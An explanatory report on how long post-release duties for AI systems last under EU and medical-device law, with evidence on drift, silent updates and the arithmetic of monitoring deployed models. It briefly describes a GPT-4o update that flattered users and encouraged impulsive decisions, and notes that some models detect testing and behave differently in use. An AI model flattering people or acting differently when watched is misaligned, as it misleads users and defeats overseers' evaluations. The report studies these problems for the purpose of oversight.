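# How long obligations on deployed AI systems should last after release

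## Which obligations continue after an AI system is released?

Post-release obligations are the duties a company still owes after it supplies an AI system to its first customer. They come from product safety, cybersecurity and product liability law, though a few rest only on contracts or the company's own published policies. The six obligations are monitoring the system's performance, supplying fixes, reporting incidents, keeping records, paying for harm, and giving notice before withdrawing the system. They start and end at different times, so a company that no longer has to repair a system may still have to compensate people the system injures.

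Most of the examples below come from the European Union, which has written rules touching all six. Its general law on AI, the AI Act, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider is a person or company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, paid or free. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer; someone chatting with an AI model at home is not one. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines both terms, along with "placing on the market", which means the first supply of a system in the EU. Here, "release" means the day of that first supply, and many legal periods run from it.

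The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. The main list of these systems, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes software for filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on that list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.

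### What starts and ends each obligation

From release, the provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on its performance, from deployers or other sources, and check that it still meets the legal requirements. This is called post-market monitoring, or usually post-market surveillance for medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the duty lasts for the system's "lifetime", a term that the Act's original 68 definitions do not include. The duty therefore has no fixed end date, and a later event would have little to restart, although another company can take over the duty by changing the system.

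The duty to supply fixes also begins at release, but the manufacturer must say when it will end. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to handle security flaws and supply updates during a support period. The manufacturer sets the period to match how long people can expect to use the product. It must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter, and buyers must be told the month and year in which it ends. A substantially modified version has its own support period. Once that version is released, the manufacturer may stop repairing older ones if their users can switch without paying for the new version or for changes to their equipment. The duty covers only weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so it does not require the manufacturer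 to fix a system that simply gives worse answers than it used to.

The duty to report a serious incident begins when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it, however long ago the system was released. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days from becoming aware of an incident to report it to the authorities, 10 if somebody died, and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. Each new incident starts a new reporting period.

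Keeping records is the simplest of the six obligations. *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its documentation for ten years after release, even if the system is heavily used or retired early. A company that modifies the system enough to become its new provider must keep its own records.

The obligation to pay for harm has two time limits, and a victim has to sue before either runs out. The limitation period is the time a victim has to sue after learning of the harm, its cause and who is responsible. The expiry period is the final cut-off for claims, counted from release whether or not the victim knows of the harm; American lawyers call it a statute of repose. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new product liability law that covers software, sets the limitation period at three years and the expiry period at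 ten, or 25 where a personal injury was slow to appear. The directive applies only to products released after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 law continues to govern older ones.

Some AI providers promise customers notice before withdrawing a model. The announcement is called deprecation, and the withdrawal itself is called retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days between the two for Claude models. On 5 June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and it did so on 5 August. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timeline. These are company policies, but for certain medical devices notice is a legal duty. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to stop supplying such a device must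 warn the authorities and the hospitals it supplies directly at least six months ahead, according to santesecu.public.lu's *Availability of MD and IVD*, which is written for manufacturers in Luxembourg. The duty covers only devices whose absence could seriously harm patients or public health. The manufacturer makes that judgement itself, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's guidance, *Interruptions or discontinuations of medical device or IVD supply*.

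A substantial modification is the event most likely to restart a period. It is a change after release that is large enough for the law to treat the product as new. Giving the system a purpose that nobody had assessed would qualify, but a routine update that the provider had planned from the start normally would not. In product liability, the ten-year expiry period then begins again on the day the changed product becomes available. The change can also move obligations from one company to another. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it. The original provider no longer has that role, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and provide access for testing.

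### Hosted, installed and open-weight systems

How a provider supplies its system decides what it can still do about these obligations after release.

A hosted system runs on the provider's own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can monitor it, correct it for every customer at once, or switch it off. When Anthropic retires a model on its own platform, requests to that model fail. But control may be split between companies. Amazon and Google, for example, also sell access to Claude models on their own platforms, where they set the retirement dates.

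An installed system runs on the customer's machines. The provider can write a fix, but the customer usually decides when to install it, and the provider knows only what the customer reports about the system's performance. When the provider retires the system, supply and support end, but the customer's copy may keep running for years.

The provider of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. The provider can publish a better version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot make them switch and may not know who they are. The AI Act defines a recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider may be able to do this in an afternoon for a system it hosts, but recalling published weights is close to impossible.

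Under EU liability law, a manufacturer remains liable for more after release if it has "manufacturer's control", meaning continuing power over the product, including the ability to supply updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It loses that defence if the defect lies in software within its control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that hosts its own model clearly has control, as does one that supplies updates to an installed system. It is much harder to say whether a developer has control over model weights that strangers downloaded two years ago.

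AI systems can still be subject to obligations after they are published openly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows an exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

### One hospital tool from release to retirement

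Suppose a company places a triage tool on the EU market on 1 March 2029, and a hospital installs it on its own servers the same day. The tool uses the nurse's notes and each patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure to rank the people waiting in the emergency department by urgency. The company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and emergency triage is on the high-risk list. The tool is also a medical device. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products under the EU's medical-device regulations, so the end date for fixes comes instead from the provider's promise to give the hospital updates for eight years, until 1 March 2037.

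On 10 May 2034 the tool gives a man with chest pain a low priority. He waits four hours and suffers lasting heart damage. The hospital tells the provider on 12 May, which starts the provider's duty to report, more than five years after release. Because the tool is a medical device, the provider must report the injury to the authorities under medical-device law. The AI Act would require a report only if the incident also breached laws protecting fundamental rights, for instance because the tool had been ranking patients of one ethnic group below others with the same symptoms.

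At first the man knows only that he waited too long. In January 2036 the hospital tells him that the tool was at fault and who made it, so he has three years from then, until January 2039, to sue. A woman whom the tool misjudged in the same month of 2034 learns the cause only in January 2038. Three years would take her to January 2041, but the expiry period ends on 1 March 2039, so she has little more than a year to sue. A third patient, whose injury stays hidden until 2045, can still sue because the cut-off for slow-appearing injuries is 1 March 2054.

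The provider has built a successor and wants to retire the old tool on 1 March 2037. Since losing it could endanger patients, the provider has to give notice by 1 September 2036. The hospital's replacement arrives late, and the old copy keeps running until 31 August 2037, six months after the promised fixes stop.

| Obligation | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 March 2029 | 31 August 2037, if "lifetime" means the time in use |
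| Supplying fixes | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2037, under the contract |
| Reporting incidents | 12 May 2034, and again with each new incident | When the provider has reported, investigated and corrected the fault |
| Giving notice | 1 September 2036 at the latest | 1 March 2037 |
| Keeping records (AI Act) | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2039 |
| Paying for harm | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2039, or 1 March 2054 for slow-appearing injuries |

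Some of these dates depend on how the provider supplies the tool. If the tool had run on the provider's own servers, both the tool and its monitoring would have stopped on 1 March 2037. If the provider had published the weights, copies might still be ranking patients in 2050.

Modifying the system would change other obligations. Suppose that on 1 October 2033 the provider supplies a version that also identifies patients who can go home without seeing a doctor, a use not foreseen in its original assessment. For harm that this version causes, the ten-year expiry period runs to 1 October 2043. If the hospital's engineers had made the same change, the hospital would have become the provider.

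### A fixed period and a changing system

Three of the six end dates in the table, those for fixes, records and harm, are counted from release on 1 March 2029, when the provider knew least about how the tool would behave in a working hospital. Counting from release makes sense for a product that doesn't change, such as a ladder, because one that has held for ten years was probably not defective when it left the factory.

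An AI system can get worse even if nobody modifies it. Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, users or surroundings. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text for data-protection professionals from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, gives the example of a university that uses software to predict how its students will perform. If the university starts teaching many courses in Chinese and the software does not account for language skills, its predictions may be wrong for students who know the subject but cannot follow the lectures. An error rate that is tolerable at a thousand outputs a day may also be unacceptable at a million, even if the software has not changed.

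EU liability law makes some allowance for changes after release. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release, and a manufacturer that still controls the product is liable for missing safety updates. But neither rule extends the directive's ten-year limit on claims. Suppose the hospital had kept using its tool, unaltered, into an eleventh year, and in the ninth year a new clinic next door had begun sending it a kind of patient for whom the tool worked poorly. A patient assessed wrongly in April 2039 would have no claim under the directive, because the ten years had ended in March.

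## How does the risk of a released system change, and how long does it take to see?

A hospital can run the same triage software for eight years and face a different risk in the last year than in the first. The inputs can drift, as when a new clinic starts sending a different kind of patient. The provider can update the system without telling its customers. People can use the system for a new purpose, or a new group of people can start using it. Outsiders can also find tools, prompts or attacks that get more out of a model that has not changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list of reasons why testing a language model before release is not enough, and adds that many systems look up their answers in a collection of documents, which also changes.

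Researchers have measured drift and silent updates much better than new uses and new tools.

### Drift in the inputs

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how a model's error changes when nobody retrains it. They used 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They trained four standard kinds of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, on each dataset, giving 128 dataset-model pairs. They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. For each one, they picked a random release date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured the model's error a random number of days after it. If the later error divided by the error at release is close to 1, the model is still about as accurate as it was at release.

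Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. In some the error grew slowly, while in others the model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for a year before it started to fail, yet a linear model trained on the same dataset stayed accurate throughout. Other models performed well even though their data visibly drifted. Drift in the data did not predict which models would fail, so monitoring a system's inputs alone may not show that it is failing, although this is easier than monitoring outcomes because inputs are available immediately and outcomes come later.

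The 91% figure combines mild and severe declines, and it comes from models that forecast a single number, so it cannot be read as the chance that a chatbot or a triage tool will get worse. Obvious failures do not inflate it, because the study used only datasets without abrupt breaks and models that started out accurate.

A system's inputs can also change within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version in 2018. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, that version is a regression model with static coefficients, so its formula stays the same when conditions in the hospital change.

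Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks around the first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many.

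The study did not measure accuracy. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But staff had more alerts to answer during an emergency, and many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, which a patient with a virus may not have.

Accuracy can also vary from one quarter to the next. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, a period in which the patients' ages, the length of the reports and the hospital's software versions all changed. It scored each model in sliding 90-day windows using F1, a measure that penalises both missed fractures and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. With ordinary training, the smallest model averaged 0.615, with a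 standard deviation of 0.100 between windows. A different training method raised the average to 0.750 and reduced the deviation to 0.084. A hospital that tested the smallest model only once, in a good quarter, could have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

### Silent updates

A provider that hosts a model can change it overnight, and its customers may notice only that something has stopped working. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 500 primes and 500 composite numbers was prime, and were told to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters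 to 4. The June version had stopped writing out its steps and called almost every number composite.

Those figures come from a corrected test. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result of that version, a drop in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so they concluded that both versions were guessing and neither was better.

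The revised study seems to contradict them, since 84% accuracy on an equal mix of primes and composites is far better than guessing. The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise.

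The critics' broader point, that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capabilities stay the same, still holds after the correction. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which the company does not repeat. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows affects which of those capabilities appear in its answers. In the study's programming task, for example, the June GPT-4 lost marks for adding text around its code, because the extra text stopped an answer from running even if the code was correct. But, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, a customer whose software crashes on the extra text still has a broken product.

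OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

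OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

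Two days is very fast. It helped that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and that anyone could recognise the flattery by reading it. A fault that affects few requests can last much longer. In a notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic said that a bug had lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 5 August and 4 September 2025. A second bug affected some answers from both Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

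Outsiders have begun to measure how often hosted models change. One method uses the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next word, which some providers report to customers. If a customer sends the same short request every hour, these probabilities should stay roughly the same, so a lasting shift suggests a change in the model or the software that runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applied this method to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Tracking one endpoint for a year costs about 14 cents.

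Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which suggests that a hosted open-weight model can change even when its published weights do not. The company hosting it can replace the surrounding software or substitute a compressed copy. The count does not show that open-weight models change more often than others, because that depends on how many of the 189 endpoints served them. When the researchers asked two hosts about the suspected changes, both declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

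Many providers do not report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's ordinary answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It also describes three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after rogue employees or bad updates altered its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A customer who runs either detection method learns that something has changed, but not whether the system got better or worse.

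### New uses and new users

OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode also describes a change that came from users rather than the company. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made this use a primary focus. The change made the same defect more dangerous, because flattery can do much more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI gave no figures for the shift, though providers can measure such changes much more easily than outsiders can.

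The evidence on new groups of people is better, because the sepsis model has run in so many hospitals. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning nearly all the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance.

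The second version of Epic's sepsis model performed better, but its performance still varied between health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed some of the cases it caught at 14.

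These studies compare different hospitals rather than following one over time. They are still relevant to how risk changes after release, because a provider that gains a new hospital as a customer takes its product to a different population. Unlike most drift, this change happens on a date the provider knows, when the new hospital switches the system on.

### New tools and attacks

The last cause has the least evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting, the tools connected to them and the other systems they interact with. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. But a regulator cannot learn from these general statements how large the effect is or how long after release it might appear.

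Chen and colleagues measured this effect in their study of GPT-4, although it was not what they set out to study. They asked the prime-number questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 got 84.0% right with the instruction and 59.6% without it. On another task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, the instruction raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points, to 83.6%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the whole gain came from a line in the prompt, and a test without that line would have badly underestimated the model.

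Years after release, someone can discover such a line, write a program that lets the model run code or search the web, or find an attack that gets past its refusals. None of these appears in the provider's list of updates, because the provider has not updated anything. But the gains may not carry over between versions. The instruction that raised the March GPT-4's score on prime numbers by 24 points raised the June version's score by 0.1 points, so an estimate of what outsiders could get out of a model holds only for the version tested.

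A provider that hosts its model can monitor its traffic for a new technique and try to block it, but a technique that works on published weights works on every copy.

### A fault that was there from the start

Sometimes the risk stays the same and only people's knowledge of it changes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an early warning is most useful.

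Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's to their different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, they had built a model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

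This case is about late discovery, although people often cite it when they discuss drift. Epic released the model in 2018. The patient data that exposed the problem were complete by October 2019, but the study based on them did not appear until 2021. Epic released the second version in November 2022, and it outperformed the first at every site in the 2026 comparison by Wong and colleagues. Yet by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, seven years after its release.

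### Why monitoring is difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release but does not measure how common each one is. The report comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI held three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the material from both into gaps, barriers and open questions.

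The difficulty that affects timing most is the lack of a correct answer to compare outputs with. Labels showing whether an output was right are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", a phrase the report quotes from one of the papers. Practitioners also had trouble detecting drift, and lacked a baseline for measuring it or an agreed threshold for acting on it. Some faults appear only over long periods, and catching them requires extra record-keeping, which costs money. Several participants said that thorough monitoring costs too much, and one said that customers have no reason to pay for it.

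The company responsible for a system is often not the one with the information about it. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the deployer tells it, and the deployer cannot see how the model works. Privacy promises and data-protection law can prevent either company from sharing records. One participant said that open-weight models are harder to monitor than other models.

Vendors also add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them, and according to one of the papers, a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Finding out how a system performs therefore requires checking real uses, or tests that look exactly like them.

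Workshop participants asked how often to re-evaluate a system. One of the papers raised the questions of what should trigger a new evaluation, when evaluations should stop, and whether withdrawing the model or releasing a more powerful one should end them. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions and do not propose a period.

### How many uses someone has to check

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of its uses, and someone checks n uses chosen at random. The chance that all n are free of error is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

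(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If nobody finds a fault in n checked uses, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher fault rate would show no faults in n uses less than 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone has to check about 30,000 uses and find no faults.

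If a hospital puts 100 patients a day through a triage tool and clinicians review every ranking, they reach 30,000 reviewed rankings in 300 days. If they review 5%, or five a day, they need 6,000 days, more than 16 years. At that rate, the count for the tool in the earlier example, released on 1 March 2029, would finish in August 2045. That is eight years after the provider would have retired the tool and six years after the ordinary ten-year limit on claims would have passed.

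| Fault rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | One hospital, all uses checked | One hospital, 5% checked | Twenty hospitals together, 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days | 60 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 600 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days | 6,000 days | 300 days |

These times are optimistic because they assume that reviewers recognise every fault they look at and that no faults turn up. If reviewers recognise only half the faults, the number of checks needed doubles. If a single fault turns up, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 checks. Even a system with a true fault rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 checks without a fault.

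As the last column of the table shows, a provider that pools results from twenty hospitals learns in 300 days what one hospital would need 6,000 days to learn. This is a good reason to give the monitoring duty to the provider. But pooling only works well if the hospitals resemble each other, and the sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to the next. If twenty equally busy hospitals average 1 fault in 10,000, nineteen of them could have no faults while the last has 1 in 500.

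For a mass-market chatbot, the number of uses is no obstacle. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had sent only one message a week, 30,000 messages would have arrived in about 36 seconds. Reading them would take much longer, 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

The rule of three also assumes a constant fault rate, which the evidence on drift and updates gives plenty of reason to doubt. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* more realistically assumes that some measure of the system's performance follows one pattern until an unknown date and a different pattern afterwards. The monitor's job is to raise an alarm soon after that date. Suppose the triage tool works perfectly for two years, and then a change in the patients raises its fault rate to 1 in 1,000. If clinicians check every use, they find the first fault after 10 days on average. If they check 5% of uses,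 they find it after 200 days on average, and they need 600 days for a 95% chance of finding one.

The number of people affected before a fault is caught depends on the share of uses checked and hardly at all on the fault rate. If 5% of uses are checked, each fault has a one-in-twenty chance of being among them, so on average the first fault caught is the twentieth to occur. With a lower fault rate, it takes longer for those twenty patients to be affected.

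### Delayed outcomes and frequent updates

The arithmetic so far applies only when a reviewer can tell at once whether an output was right, which is often impossible. Suppose a lender uses software to score loan applicants, and it takes two years to find out whether a borrower repays. The lender still reaches its 30,000th decision on day 300, but doesn't learn the last of those outcomes until day 1,030. By the time the first outcome arrives, the system has scored 73,000 people. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so if the software wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, waiting longer will not reveal it.

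Frequent updates can also make it impossible to rule out rare faults. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If the provider of the triage tool did the same, and each update could affect any of the tool's rankings, the count of checks would have to restart each time. In ten weeks, clinicians could make about 7,000 checks if they reviewed every ranking, enough to rule out a fault rate of about 1 in 2,300. If they reviewed 5%, they would make 350 checks, enough to rule out only 1 in 117. Neither would ever be enough to rule out 1 in 10,000, even if the product stayed on the market for thirty years. And if outcomes took three months to arrive, every result would concern a version that the hospital no longer used.

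If an update leaves most behaviour unchanged, earlier checks should still count for something, and the provider need not start from zero. But the provider has to show that the update was this limited, and its own expectations are weak evidence, since OpenAI wrongly expected its April update to be subtle. Even a real improvement on one task is weak evidence of how the system will perform on another. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts but worse at identifying primes.

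Testing each new version on a fixed set of old cases avoids much of this wait. A provider with 30,000 past patients with known outcomes can run a new version on all of them before release, without waiting for new patients or their outcomes. The bound then applies to patients like those in the set. It does not cover patients whom a new clinic started sending last month, or kinds of fault that the test doesn't score. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its pre-release tests because they didn't score sycophancy.

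A hospital could instead refuse all updates so that it could finish its count. It would learn more about that version, but the version's inputs would keep drifting, and the hospital would miss the provider's security fixes.

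## How long are medical products watched after approval?

CAISI's report left open how often to re-evaluate an AI system and when to stop. Medical regulators have had to decide both for drugs, implants and scanners, and they have chosen different periods. The United States can order a study lasting up to about three years. The European Union and Great Britain make device manufacturers collect data for as long as a device is supposed to work. Companies that sell medicines in the EU report every six months at first and then less often, with no final date.

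### A study with an end date

Section 522 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order a manufacturer to study a medical device that is on sale or about to be. According to the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022), the device must belong to one of the two higher risk classes and meet at least one further condition: its failure would probably do serious harm, it is likely to be used in many young patients, it stays in the body for more than a year, or it keeps people alive outside hospitals and similar facilities.

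Every order begins with a question about public health. The FDA might want to know how often a malfunction mentioned in incident reports really occurs, or whether a device that did well on a surrogate measure before approval also helps patients. If FDA staff decide that existing data can't answer the question, the manufacturer has 30 days to propose a study and 15 months to begin it. The FDA can order prospective surveillance, which collects new data from that point on, for up to 36 months. A longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or dispute resolution. However, if many children will use the device, the FDA can order a longer study when it needs the time to see how the device affects growth and development.

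The FDA's *21 C.F.R. § 822.15* ties the length of each device study to the question in the FDA's order. The agency can require up to 36 months of study without the manufacturer's consent, so that figure is a legal limit, not an estimate of how long device problems take to appear.

A manufacturer can take four and a half years after the FDA's order to finish, if it uses all 15 months allowed to start, collects data for 36 months and takes the three months allowed for its final report. The FDA can also issue the order at any time after approval, so the device may already have been in use for a decade.

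For an AI tool, such a study would suit a narrow question, for example whether the tool misses strokes in patients over 80. It would do little to detect drift, which could begin the month after the study ended.

### Surveillance for as long as the device should work

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its "entire lifetime". They must report their findings more often for riskier devices. Manufacturers update the report when necessary for class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, at least every two years for class IIa, and at least every year for classes IIb and III.

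For devices in class IIa and above, the manufacturer must write a periodic safety update report. In it, the manufacturer reassesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, gives sales figures, and estimates how many people use the device and what their characteristics are. The user estimate could be useful for AI devices, because it should show that a new group of patients is using the device even if nobody has yet noticed a wrong answer.

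Manufacturers also have to watch for trends between reports. If minor incidents become significantly more frequent or more severe, and the rise could worsen the balance of benefit and risk, the manufacturer must tell the authorities. It must choose the statistical method and the observation period in advance. This comes close to an alarm for drift, but manufacturers count incidents rather than errors, so a triage tool that ranks a patient too low adds to the count only if somebody notices.

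The manufacturer largely decides what "lifetime" means. MDCG's *Guidance on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR)* (2022), a non-binding document written by a group of national representatives, defines it as the period, stated in the device's documents, during which the manufacturer expects the device to remain safe and effective. Reports continue until that period has ended for the last unit sold. An implant that can sit on a shelf for three years and then work in the body for ten needs reports for 13 years after the last one goes on sale. If the stated lifetime is longer than 10 years, or 15 for implants, that limit applies instead. RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations* quotes later guidance from the same group, which adds that data collection must continue between reports.

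Suppose the maker of the triage tool in the earlier example had stated a lifetime of eight years. For the copy the hospital installed on 1 March 2029, the reports could stop on 1 March 2037, although the hospital kept using it until 31 August. The maker could also have stated five years, which would mean fewer reports to write. An implant's lifetime has some physical basis, since engineers can load a hip joint until it cracks. Software does not wear out, so its maker has no equivalent test. Lifetime surveillance also assumes that the manufacturer stays in business.

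Great Britain adopted a similar system on 16 June 2025. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) define a surveillance period that begins when the manufacturer supplies the first unit of a model and ends when the last unit reaches the end of its lifetime. Manufacturers report at least every three years on the lowest-risk devices, every two years on class IIa devices and every year on the rest. They keep their surveillance records for the whole period, or for 10 years (15 for implants) if that is longer. Unlike the EU guidance, the British regulations do not cap reporting.

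Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) accepts that people often use devices for longer than the manufacturer planned. Its *Introduction and scope* (2025) notes that hospitals keep large scanners because new ones are expensive, and that owners sell wheelchairs second-hand, sometimes several times. The agency encourages manufacturers, but does not require them, to keep collecting data for as long as they can reasonably expect anyone to use the device. This would catch late risks and show whether the stated lifetime was right.

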